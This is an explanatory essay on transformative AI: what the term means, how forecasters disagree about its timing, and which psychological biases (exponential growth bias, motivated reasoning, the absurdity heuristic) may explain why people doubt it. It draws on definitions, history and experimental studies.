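# Why a world transformed by advanced AI is hard to take seriously, and how to imagine it

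## What is claimed about a transformed world, and who doubts it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and of the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined the term in 2016. People have argued since then over whether such AI is coming, how soon, and whether anyone can know. Many who accept that AI is improving fast still cannot take seriously the possibility that it will transform the world. Their disbelief may be an error or sound judgement, and deciding which starts with understanding the claim.

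### How large a change

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, followed the one-line definition above with a longer one, because the short one leaves so much to judgement. Under the longer definition, AI is transformative if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size. It also qualifies if it could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Finally, it qualifies if technology that consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

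AI would not need to resemble a human mind to transform the world. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would fall well short of AGI but might still be transformative.

The longer definition is mostly about what AI *could* do, while the short one is about what happens to the world, and this difference causes much confusion later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. First, an ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then products and workplaces adopt it. Finally, its effects on productivity, jobs or security become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts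 AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

For the first 99% of human history the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century*, and since about 1800 it has grown by more than 2% a year. An economy takes about 700 years to double at 0.1% and 35 years at 2%. Forecasters often take "transformative" to mean a further tenfold acceleration, to growth of around 20% a year, which would double the economy in less than four years. By a person's thirtieth birthday, the economy would have grown about 237-fold since their birth, compared with 1.8-fold at 2%. This growth would supposedly come from AI that does research and paid work itself, so that output no longer depends on how many scientists and workers there are.

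People who first encounter the term "transformative AI" tend to imagine a smaller change than it is meant to describe. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, attributed this partly to loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than anything that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the later "industrial revolutions". He also cautioned that the eventual effect of industry may have been all but certain by 1810, although most of it had yet to arrive, and that AI could likewise settle the outcome well before people experience it.

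The statistician Nate Silver proposes a rougher measure, the "technological Richter scale", in his book *On the Edge*. He models it on the earthquake scale, so each whole step up means ten times the effect, and inventions of that size are about ten times rarer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes Silver's description at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
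|---|---|---|
| 6 | On the short list for technology of the year | Post-it notes; the VCR, near the top of the band |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position |

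These ratings are subjective. Silver puts the blockchain in the 7s, but when Mowshowitz polled his followers on how it compared with level-6 inventions, it lost so badly that he lowered it to a low 6 at best. The scale still helps clarify the disagreement about AI. Agriculture is a 9, so calling AI transformative means rating it 9 or higher. A sceptic who compares AI with electricity is predicting an 8, which is still enormous by ordinary standards.

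### Where the idea comes from

The British statistician I. J. Good made the core argument when little AI existed. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would no longer need to work. He thought that whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on the machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version of the argument that people still quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones.

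The weak point is the word "again", because each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Sarma and colleagues describe a school of thought that expects such bottlenecks to limit the pace even when AI does much of the research. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would transform society in "an unimaginable way". He thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the year 2000, but none was.

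Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first published his idea that such a world would be unimaginable in a 1983 magazine piece, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the world stop working. His evidence came partly from his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate technology carefully. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but now their extrapolations reached it in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future".

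Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. In that case, hardware progress would level off early in the twenty-first century, and the resulting golden age would also be the end of progress.

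Karnofsky's 2016 definition moved the discussion from the nature of machine minds to the size of their consequences. His 2021 essays, *The Most Important Century*, went further and argued that every view of humanity's long-run future looks wild when examined, even those that sound dull.

### What AI can do in 2026

Current AI systems are powerful but uneven. The research group METR rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured in the hours a human professional would need. Sarma and colleagues report that METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was scoring about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation. That month, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to be "instrumental in creating itself". According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report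 2026* (2026), driverless cars had reached mass deployment with promising early safety records, while robots struggled in unstructured surroundings and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, failed about one attempt in three. These figures all date from before the summer, so they understate what the newer models of late 2026 can do.

### Three positions

Some people who look at this record expect **large change soon**. Sarma and colleagues call the most committed of them "scaling maximalists", who think that more computing power and AI that helps with AI research will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. The mechanism he describes is Good's loop,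 in which systems skilled at coding and research build their successors. His forecasts call for some caution because he sells these systems, and the firms with the boldest timelines often have the most money already committed. Mowshowitz has no such product and goes at least as far. When GPT-4 was typical of the best models, he thought an 8 was already certain and that any substantial advance beyond the next generation would carry AI through 9 to 10.

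Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to bring **gradual change over decades**, as electricity and the internet did. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow part is getting people and institutions to use what engineers invent. A normal technology can still have large effects. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up the future of labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), by the journalist Derek Thompson, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

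These two camps may be closer than they look. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, reads Narayanan as allowing a continuous path to something close to AGI within a few decades. If that reading is right, the camps disagree much more about how fast the change will come than about how large it will eventually be. Many researchers belong to neither camp. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun thinks that language models of the present kind cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. But he has also said that human-level AI will take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance of much longer.

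Others hold that there is **no basis for forecasting either outcome**. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it, and in one analysis of 95 past predictions, the experts' were indistinguishable from the amateurs'. Abilities also advance unevenly, so there may be no single threshold to put a date on. Sarma and colleagues, who set out these objections, add that the field may not yet agree on what counts as evidence, in which case more data will not settle the matter. Social effects are even harder to foresee. As *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out, AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted did not happen.

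I think it is easy to take more comfort from this last position than it offers.

The objection counts against confident dismissal as much as confident prediction, because someone with no grounds for saying that transformation will come by 2035 also has none for saying that it won't. It also doesn't rule out estimating a probability. Karnofsky called very high uncertainty the only defensible position and still put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

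### Possible, likely soon, and easy to picture

A transformed world raises three separate questions: whether it is possible, whether it is likely soon, and whether we can picture it. People often answer one and think they have answered another.

The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, both of whom Vinge cites, argued against the idea of thinking machines. Their arguments bear less on whether a transformed world is possible than they might seem to, because Karnofsky's definition does not require a machine to be conscious or humanlike. LeCun accepts that such a world is possible but disputes the route to it. Vinge thought the change was possible and likely within decades, but also that nobody could picture the world after it. If he was right, we should expect to be unable to picture that world, so our failure to do so is poor evidence against him. It is no evidence for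 him either, and a prediction with so little detail is hard to check. Conversely, science fiction readers can picture a galactic empire in detail, but nobody expects one by 2040.

### Credence, conditional probability, scenarios and forecasts

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 100%. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% credence on each of a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, those credences were good.

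A credence of exactly zero is a special case. Good, who was a Bayesian statistician, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could in principle change his mind, as Gizmodo recounts. The arithmetic shows why he bothered. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will transform the world by 2040, which is odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is twenty times more likely if the transformation is coming than if it isn't would raise those odds to 20 to 99, or about 17%. The same evidence would leave someone who started at 0% still at 0%, because twenty times zero is zero.

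A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will be able to do most scientific research by 2035, and a 50% chance that economic growth will triple within ten years *if* that happens. She then has a 20% chance of both (0.4 × 0.5). Ben agrees about the 50% but gives the research ability only a 10% chance, so he ends up at 5%. Their only disagreement is about how likely such AI is. Mowshowitz wishes sceptics would argue in this form, and say that they expect about an 8 but would worry if they expected a 9.

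A forecast gives a probability to a claim that people can check later. For example, it might give a 30% chance that driverless cars will carry most taxi passengers in Phoenix by the end of 2030. A scenario is a detailed story, with dates, of one way the future could go, and it may not include a probability. One might follow a Phoenix taxi driver who loses half her fares in 2028 and retrains as a fleet mechanic the year after. If she is still driving in 2031, that alone does not refute the forecast, which gave a 70% chance that driverless cars would not be carrying most passengers by then. The scenario may also have been worth writing even though it didn't come true. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

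## Finding where the disbelief comes from

Someone can follow the case for transformative AI, find no fault in it and still not believe it. Psychologists have described several habits of mind that might explain this. Most of their experiments concern savings accounts, epidemics or people's own personalities, and only a few concern AI. The link between these habits and disbelief in transformative AI is therefore often an untested inference.

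### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a steadily doubling quantity grows. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation on how people judge AI, gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and doubles every day. On day 27 about 67 million people have it, less than 1% of a world population of 7.5 billion, and about 34 million of those cases are new that day. Someone who expects 34 million new cases every day would predict a total of about 300 million a week later, or 4% of humanity. But seven more doublings multiply the total by 128, so everyone has the disease by day 34.

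The example assumes the doubling continues. Real epidemics slow as fewer people are left to infect, and the first 27 days of figures would not show when that will happen.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. They showed people the start of a growing series, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to continue it by intuition. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Han Timmers later summed up the answers in a formula. If the true growth factor per step is e^b, people answer as if it were roughly e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. When a quantity doubles at each step, a person with a β of 0.2 answers as if it grew by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. After ten steps the quantity has grown 1,024-fold, but the person expects fourfold growth.

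The 1975 experiment may not deserve its fame. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argued that it had serious design flaws, which the many scientists who cited it during the COVID-19 pandemic had missed, and that Wagenaar and Sagaria fell for the bias they were studying. This mistake is easy to make. In 2024 the University of Kansas, in *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, quoted Meikle comparing a billion dollars with a penny doubled 64 times, and gave the second as more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

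Better experiments have since found the same bias. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), tested 569 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Participants answered ten questions about which starting sums would make two investments end up equal. They had a week, could use calculators or ask friends, and earned more for accurate answers. Levy and Tasoff gave each person an accuracy score, α, by fitting the answers to this formula for the perceived value of one dollar after T periods at interest rate i:

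perceived value = (1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

A person with α = 1 compounds correctly, and a person with α = 0 adds the same interest every period. If $100 grows by 10% a period for 20 periods, the true result is $673. A person with α = 0 expects $300, and a person at the sample's median of 0.6 expects about $401. About a third of the participants scored 0, and 96% scored below 1. Most could calculate the interest for a single period correctly, so the errors came from compounding. More education did not reduce the bias.

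Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that American households with stronger exponential growth bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences between them. They used answers to an interest-rate question in national surveys from 1977 and 1983, in which 98% of people underestimated the rate.

COVID-19 let psychologists study how people perceive exponential growth while they were living through it. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling every three days. In the first, participants guessed the case totals for the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on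 average underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They misjudged how fast cases were growing rather than consistently underestimating the number of cases.

The other two studies tried to correct the error. In one, a three-sentence reminder that cases kept doubling brought people's estimates closer to the real curve. In the third study, everyone learned the current total and the doubling time. Half then estimated the total 15 days ahead directly, while the other half first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher. Both corrections also raised support for social distancing, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, researchers in Germany reported similar effects from teaching people about the bias.

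Levy and Tasoff let some participants plot the growth of $100 on a graph, but this did not correct the bias. Knowing about the bias is not enough either. In an experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of those asked to estimate case numbers expected other people to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. Stating the growth as a doubling time reduced the error. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated future growth from a graph with an ordinary scale and overestimated it from one with a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity. Charts of AI progress often use logarithmic scales, so their readers may overestimate future growth.

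### Whether the bias explains doubts about AI

Writers often assume that people misunderstand exponential growth in AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a trend of AI capabilities doubling every seven months, or more than tripling each year, and suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". This is an inference, since the paper doesn't measure how people extrapolate AI progress.

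Meikle tried to measure how much people underestimate compound growth by having 455 people guess, without calculating, how $1 would grow at various rates. At 10% a year, 61% guessed too low for year 20. When the money doubled every year, 92% guessed too low, and the typical guess was $1.03 million below the true total of about $1.05 million. So the error increases with the rate of growth, which is what one would expect if it distorted views of AI, but the study only asked about money.

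Two of his other studies asked about AI directly. In September 2017, 213 people estimated the year in which computers would manage, or had already managed, each of 12 tasks. The median answer was 2020 for beating a professional poker player, which an AI program had done earlier that year. It was 2030 for identifying types of cancer in patients, which Meikle dated to 2016, and 15% said "never" for that task. These people were underestimating AI, but they may have missed the news rather than misjudged a curve.

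In Meikle's second study, the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts had in earlier surveys, the opposite of what he had predicted. He asked 388 people when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and when they would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge must fail to tell the machine from a human by typed conversation. The public's median date for a 50% chance of machines doing most jobs was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For the Turing test, it was 2030, compared with 2040. The experts had answered between four and eight years earlier, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that ordinary people are especially slow to expect advanced AI.

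For the dissertation, Meikle asked the AI researcher Stuart Russell when driverless cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who considered himself more pessimistic than most experts, said probably not until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055, and Meikle took the gap as a sign that the public was underestimating technology. At the end of 2026, driverless cars carry paying passengers in several cities but cover a tiny share of the country's miles, so the public's estimate may turn out to be closer.

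Forecasters have been too cautious on other questions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, underestimated progress on two difficult AI tests in a contest that began in 2021. They did so again in a later round, and AI experts underestimated it by more. The reason might be growth bias, ordinary caution, or a breakthrough that nobody had grounds to expect.

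Other doubters understand compounding well. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, to METR's data on how long a task AI can complete. In their fit, the curve had already passed the point where growth starts to slow, whereas METR had put that point far in the future. Ge and colleagues presented this as a sign of how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and did not offer their own forecast. Their data end before the models of mid and late 2026, so such doubts should be tested with newer measurements rather than answered with stories about lily pads or grains of rice.

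### Not wanting it to be true

Essays on AI-safety forums often explain disbelief as denial. In a typical version, a scientist who finds the subject frightening gets annoyed at the question and insists that the dangers are imaginary, or a manager whose career depends on AI avoids thinking about them. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, gives a similar account. It draws on "normalcy bias", the tendency to carry on as usual in a disaster, and notes that about 1,000 people in the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001 shut down their computers or finished other office tasks before they left. Its best evidence about AI comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who said of coming late to worries about AI risk, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it".

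Bengio's account is some evidence because he is describing his own mind, although people often misremember why they once held a view. The general mechanism is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether one likes the conclusion it supports. In this case, Meikle's experiments do concern AI.

The most ingenious of them had 802 participants. Some chose how intelligent computers were compared with humans, and others compared computers with chimpanzees. All of them also chose how much more intelligent computers became each year. Meikle used those figures to calculate how the two would compare after 50 years, then asked participants whether they agreed with the result. For example, a person who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers became 50% more intelligent every year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent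 than humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen the faster growth rates, the gap was wider, with averages of 4.31 and 4.89.

The chimpanzee comparison is clever because both versions use the same calculation. A general distrust of very large numbers should lower both scores equally, so the difference suggests that people resist the idea of machines surpassing humans in particular. The effect is small, though, and people who saw the human version still leaned slightly towards agreement.

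In another experiment, 639 people rated their agreement with statements about the future, written in one of three forms. One neutral statement was that by 2060 machines would be able to do most tasks that humans can do today. The cheerful form added that this would free people to pursue their passions, and the grim form added that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral statements, 4.15 for the cheerful ones and 3.66 for the grim ones. Meikle interpreted this as wishful thinking, but at least part of the difference could be explained more simply by doubts about the added claims. Someone who expects machines to do most tasks may still doubt, as many economists do, that mass unemployment would follow, and so agree less with the grim version.

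In a last experiment, 909 people again agreed more with a desirable outcome than an unwelcome one (4.09 against 3.48). The experiment found no evidence that fast growth made people reject bad news especially strongly. Meikle and Bryan Bonner later published a paper based on two experiments of this kind.

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* describes two experiments on German citizens, with hypotheses and methods registered in advance. People's existing attitudes towards AI had a substantial effect on how they reasoned about its use in three areas of public policy. This supports the part of the denial account that says feelings about AI bias judgement about it. But the experiments were about AI in public services, and an enthusiast's attitudes can bias judgement as much as a sceptic's. The forum stories have the same weakness. A manager at an AI company has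 motives both to play down AI's dangers and to exaggerate its power, so we can't tell from motive alone which way the manager's opinion leans.

### Expecting change to stop

The "end of history illusion" is people's belief that they have changed a lot in the past but will change little in the future. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson named it in a 2013 paper in *Science*, which studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At nearly every age, people who looked ahead expected less change than people ten years older remembered. In one of the studies, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform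 now.

Critics have pointed out that most of these comparisons are between different people, and that memory may exaggerate past change. Another objection, a statistical one, is that the best guess can be no change even when change is certain. Suppose a woman rates her liking for jazz at 5 out of 10, and in ten years it is equally likely to be 3 or 7. Her best single guess is 5, although her rating is certain to change by two points.

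The basic pattern seems to recur. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura compared Americans and Japanese in 2022 and found a larger gap between remembered and predicted change among the Americans. Any connection to AI is a guess. The participants were predicting their own characters, and someone who expects to like the same music at 50 as at 40 might still expect the economy to change beyond recognition. At most, the illusion might make it hard for people to imagine *themselves* in a changed world, with different work and wants.

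### Distance

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or social relation, or that may never happen. Someone moving house next year might think of it as "starting a new life", but by the day before the move they are thinking about boxes and tape. On this theory, people would think about a world transformed by AI in general terms and feel little, because it is distant in nearly all these ways.

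A 2015 meta-analysis by Cheryl Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 experiments and found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstract thinking. But any bias in which studies researchers publish also biases a meta-analysis, and some later attempts to replicate individual results have failed. In 2019, Stefan Trautmann reported repeated failures to replicate one well-known effect, in which distance in one respect makes people less sensitive to distance in another. He also argued that the theory was too vague to give precise predictions.

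That looseness is a problem when we apply the theory to AI. According to Trope and Liberman, people who think about the distant future give more weight to how desirable something is and less to how feasible it is. This ought to make the practical obstacles to transformative AI less prominent, and so make it easier to believe in. The theory is a much better fit for someone who agrees that everything will change but feels nothing about it than for someone who disagrees.

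A recent University of Zurich study on AI, reported by SciTechDaily, appears to fit this pattern. More than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States worried more about AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, than about threats to humanity's survival. Reading warnings of catastrophe did not make them less concerned about present harms. But the researchers did not test whether distance caused the difference. The respondents may have thought the immediate harms more likely, and several of those harms had already happened.

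### What people overlook about extinction

Some predictions about advanced AI include human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British universities judge such an outcome. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants in the study compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

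Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because extinction also prevents all future generations from existing. Only about 23% of the members of the British public who saw the plain question agreed. The share was higher when people were asked about zebras instead or reminded of the long-term consequences, and highest when they were told that the survivors would go on to build a very good future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend not to consider the lost future unless prompted. The main result held across their samples.

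None of the catastrophes involved AI, and the question was how bad an outcome would be, not how likely. Neglect of the long term could therefore explain why someone who believes in a risk of extinction does little about it, but it cannot explain why someone else does not believe in the risk.

### Pictures from science fiction

Research on fiction suggests that there are already many pictures of a world transformed by AI. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction in 2019 and sorted their visions of AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope for a life of ease, for example, is paired with the fear of becoming obsolete, and the hope for dominance over enemies with the fear of a machine uprising. This seems to count against another explanation common on AI-safety forums, that people cannot take a transformed world seriously because they have no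 picture of it. On this account, they ask for a concrete story, get abstract principles in reply, and lose interest.

With Kate Coughlan, they then surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about these eight visions. Only two produced more excitement than concern, and many respondents thought of AI as robots. So the public has mostly worrying images of advanced AI. It may lack images of the changes that economists and AI companies argue about, which are harder to show on film, such as a research laboratory where software does all the work.

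PauseAI suggests that films about AI make people less worried, because the hero usually wins in fiction and audiences learn to expect a happy ending. People on the forums also say that a prediction can sound silly because it resembles a film, even when they have no answer to the argument. *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (Young and Carpenter, 2018), a US survey experiment on autonomous weapons, found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. This points towards films increasing concern, though people who already fear armed robots may also choose different films. People can also oppose these weapons without believing that AI will transform the world.

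It is plausible that associations with films make serious predictions seem ridiculous, and several people say this happens to them, but there is much less evidence for it than for growth bias. Psychologists have also found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely, so a film might make a prediction either easier or harder to believe.

### Which one is at work

These questions may help someone who doubts that AI will transform the world, and who wants to know why, to tell the mechanisms apart.

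- Take the current level of some AI ability and a doubling time you accept, and write down the value after each doubling for five years. Does the last figure shock you? If so, growth bias probably shaped your first guess. If you reject the figure because you expect the doubling to stop, you have an argument about the trend, and you should be able to say what would stop it.
- Would you find the same prediction as hard to believe if its consequences were pleasant, or if it concerned some other species? A large difference suggests motivated reasoning. Someone who is excited about AI should ask the same question with unpleasant consequences.
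- Can you imagine the world changing, but not your own job, tastes or daily routine? That resembles the end of history illusion.
- Do you believe the prediction when asked and then feel nothing about it? Distance may be the reason, or, if the prediction involves extinction, a failure to think about the generations who would never live. In either case what is missing is feeling or concern, and your estimate of the probability may be perfectly sound.
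- When you picture the claim, do you see a scene from a film? Try restating it without robots. If it is still unconvincing, the film was not the problem. If it merely sounds absurd, that is the absurdity heuristic, the habit of judging a claim improbable because it is unlike anything familiar.

A person can answer yes to several of these and still be right to doubt. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) compares the mood after ChatGPT's launch to a beach where the sea has drawn back and most people carry on as if nothing had changed. The comparison describes complacency well if a wave is coming, but it gives no reason to think that one is. A woman who badly underestimates compound interest may predict that AI progress will slow by 2030, and she may be right because the data or the electricity runs out. Showing that she is wrong would require evidence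 about data and electricity.

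## Deciding when a feeling of absurdity is evidence

Someone can rule out the influence of growth bias, wishful thinking and film robots and still find the prediction of a transformed world absurd. That feeling is some evidence against the prediction, because most claims that sound absurd are false, and a person who ignored it would waste a lot of time on ideas like perpetual-motion machines. But people have also found things absurd that happened soon afterwards.

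### How the heuristic works

The usual account of the absurdity heuristic comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), he describes it as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. For example, people guess that a shy man with a tidy desk is a librarian rather than a farmer, even where farmers are far more common. In the absurdity heuristic, people judge something unlikely because it doesn't resemble what they know. An egg unscrambling itself is unlike anything eggs do, so we correctly judge it improbable.

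Yudkowsky suspects that people react more strongly to an absurd claim when it would ruin a plan or suggests a swindle. If someone says they saw a little blue man in the street, the claim is odd, but it becomes alarming if they add that he will bring you a pot of gold if you hand over your wallet. This might explain why people ridicule predictions about technology so fiercely, since the predictions often come with a request for money or new laws.

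He thinks the heuristic misleads people in three circumstances. One is when they know the underlying laws. Most objects fall, so a rising one looks absurd, but anyone who can calculate the lift of a helium balloon should trust the calculation. Another is when they have abstract evidence of some other kind, such as statistics, and the impression drowns it out. The last is when the thing they are predicting changes its outward appearance over the period in question, so that resemblance to the present is a poor guide. Yudkowsky puts human society in this group, over spans of about fifty years. He doesn't conclude that anything goes, because nothing that happened in the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. (A commenter replied that nuclear reactions did break the 1850 version, and that physicists rescued the law by counting mass as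 energy.)

He also makes the bolder claim that, over the last few centuries, people who called things absurd predicted the future worse than people who said "I don't know" would have. Another commenter objected that he considers only the absurd-sounding things that came true.

Whether a feeling of absurdity is evidence depends on what probability "absurd" stands for. Suppose ten claims sound absurd and one of them comes true. A simple way to score a forecaster is to multiply the probabilities they gave to what happened. A higher score is better.

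| Probability given to each of the ten claims | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% ("I don't know") | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.039 |
| 1% | 0.009 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 |

If one of ten absurd-sounding claims turns out to be true, a forecaster who gave each claim a 1% chance assigned about nine times as much probability to the actual outcomes as one who gave each 50%. A forecaster who gave each claim 0.01% assigned only about a tenth as much as the one who said 50%. The one-in-ten rate is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. But unless the real rate is tiny, a feeling of absurdity is a good reason to lower a credence, though not almost to zero.

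### Why the future looks absurd beforehand

In a sequel on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Why is the Future So Absurd?*, Yudkowsky asked why the future keeps turning out stranger than people expected. He started with hindsight bias, the tendency to think you would have predicted an outcome once you know it. The reader of a history book learns about the three factors that mattered and feels that anyone could have worked out the result, but people at the time were also watching a hundred other factors that turned out not to matter. A reader who finds the past predictable will expect the future to be predictable too, and will distrust any forecast that doesn't look like an obvious next step.

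Yudkowsky also suspects that history leads people to think the world becomes less absurd over time, because conditions that now seem bizarre, such as nearly everyone being a peasant farmer and women having no vote, gave way to ones that seem normal. To counter this, he suggests imagining history in reverse, as if you woke up to find that your electrical appliances had vanished and you were a peasant farmer. A future equally far from the present should feel at least as strange, even if it is pleasant. He also thinks people picture one change at a time, no larger than the largest they remember, while the future brings many changes together.

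Psychologists have good evidence for hindsight bias, but the rest is Yudkowsky's conjecture.

One commenter on the sequel pointed out that expecting absurd things in general is different from believing in any one of them. Suppose a hundred independent developments sound absurd today, and each has a 5% chance of happening this century. It makes sense to bet against each one, yet the chance that none will happen is only about 0.6%. Transformative AI is one particular development, so the strangeness of history isn't enough to show that it will happen, even combined with Karnofsky's point that every long-run future looks wild.

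### When to stop investigating

Nobody has time to investigate every strange claim, and investigating one may not get rid of the feeling that it is absurd. After the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made fun of Neom, Saudi Arabia's plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland, a reader complained that mockery was not an argument. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that even if he had carefully calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check that against their other projects, but then he would be assuming that they had no secret construction technology, and his only reason would be that the idea sounds absurd. People have to question some assumptions to avoid being closed-minded, but they would never finish if they questioned all of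 them.

Alexander thinks a writer can stop arguing at the first point where readers agree, but not when readers are divided. When he was young, a friend recommended a book of studies that claimed to prove extrasensory perception. He looked for rebuttals but found only ridicule, which didn't help him find out what was wrong with the studies. Readers disagree about AI too, so ridicule is equally unhelpful to them.

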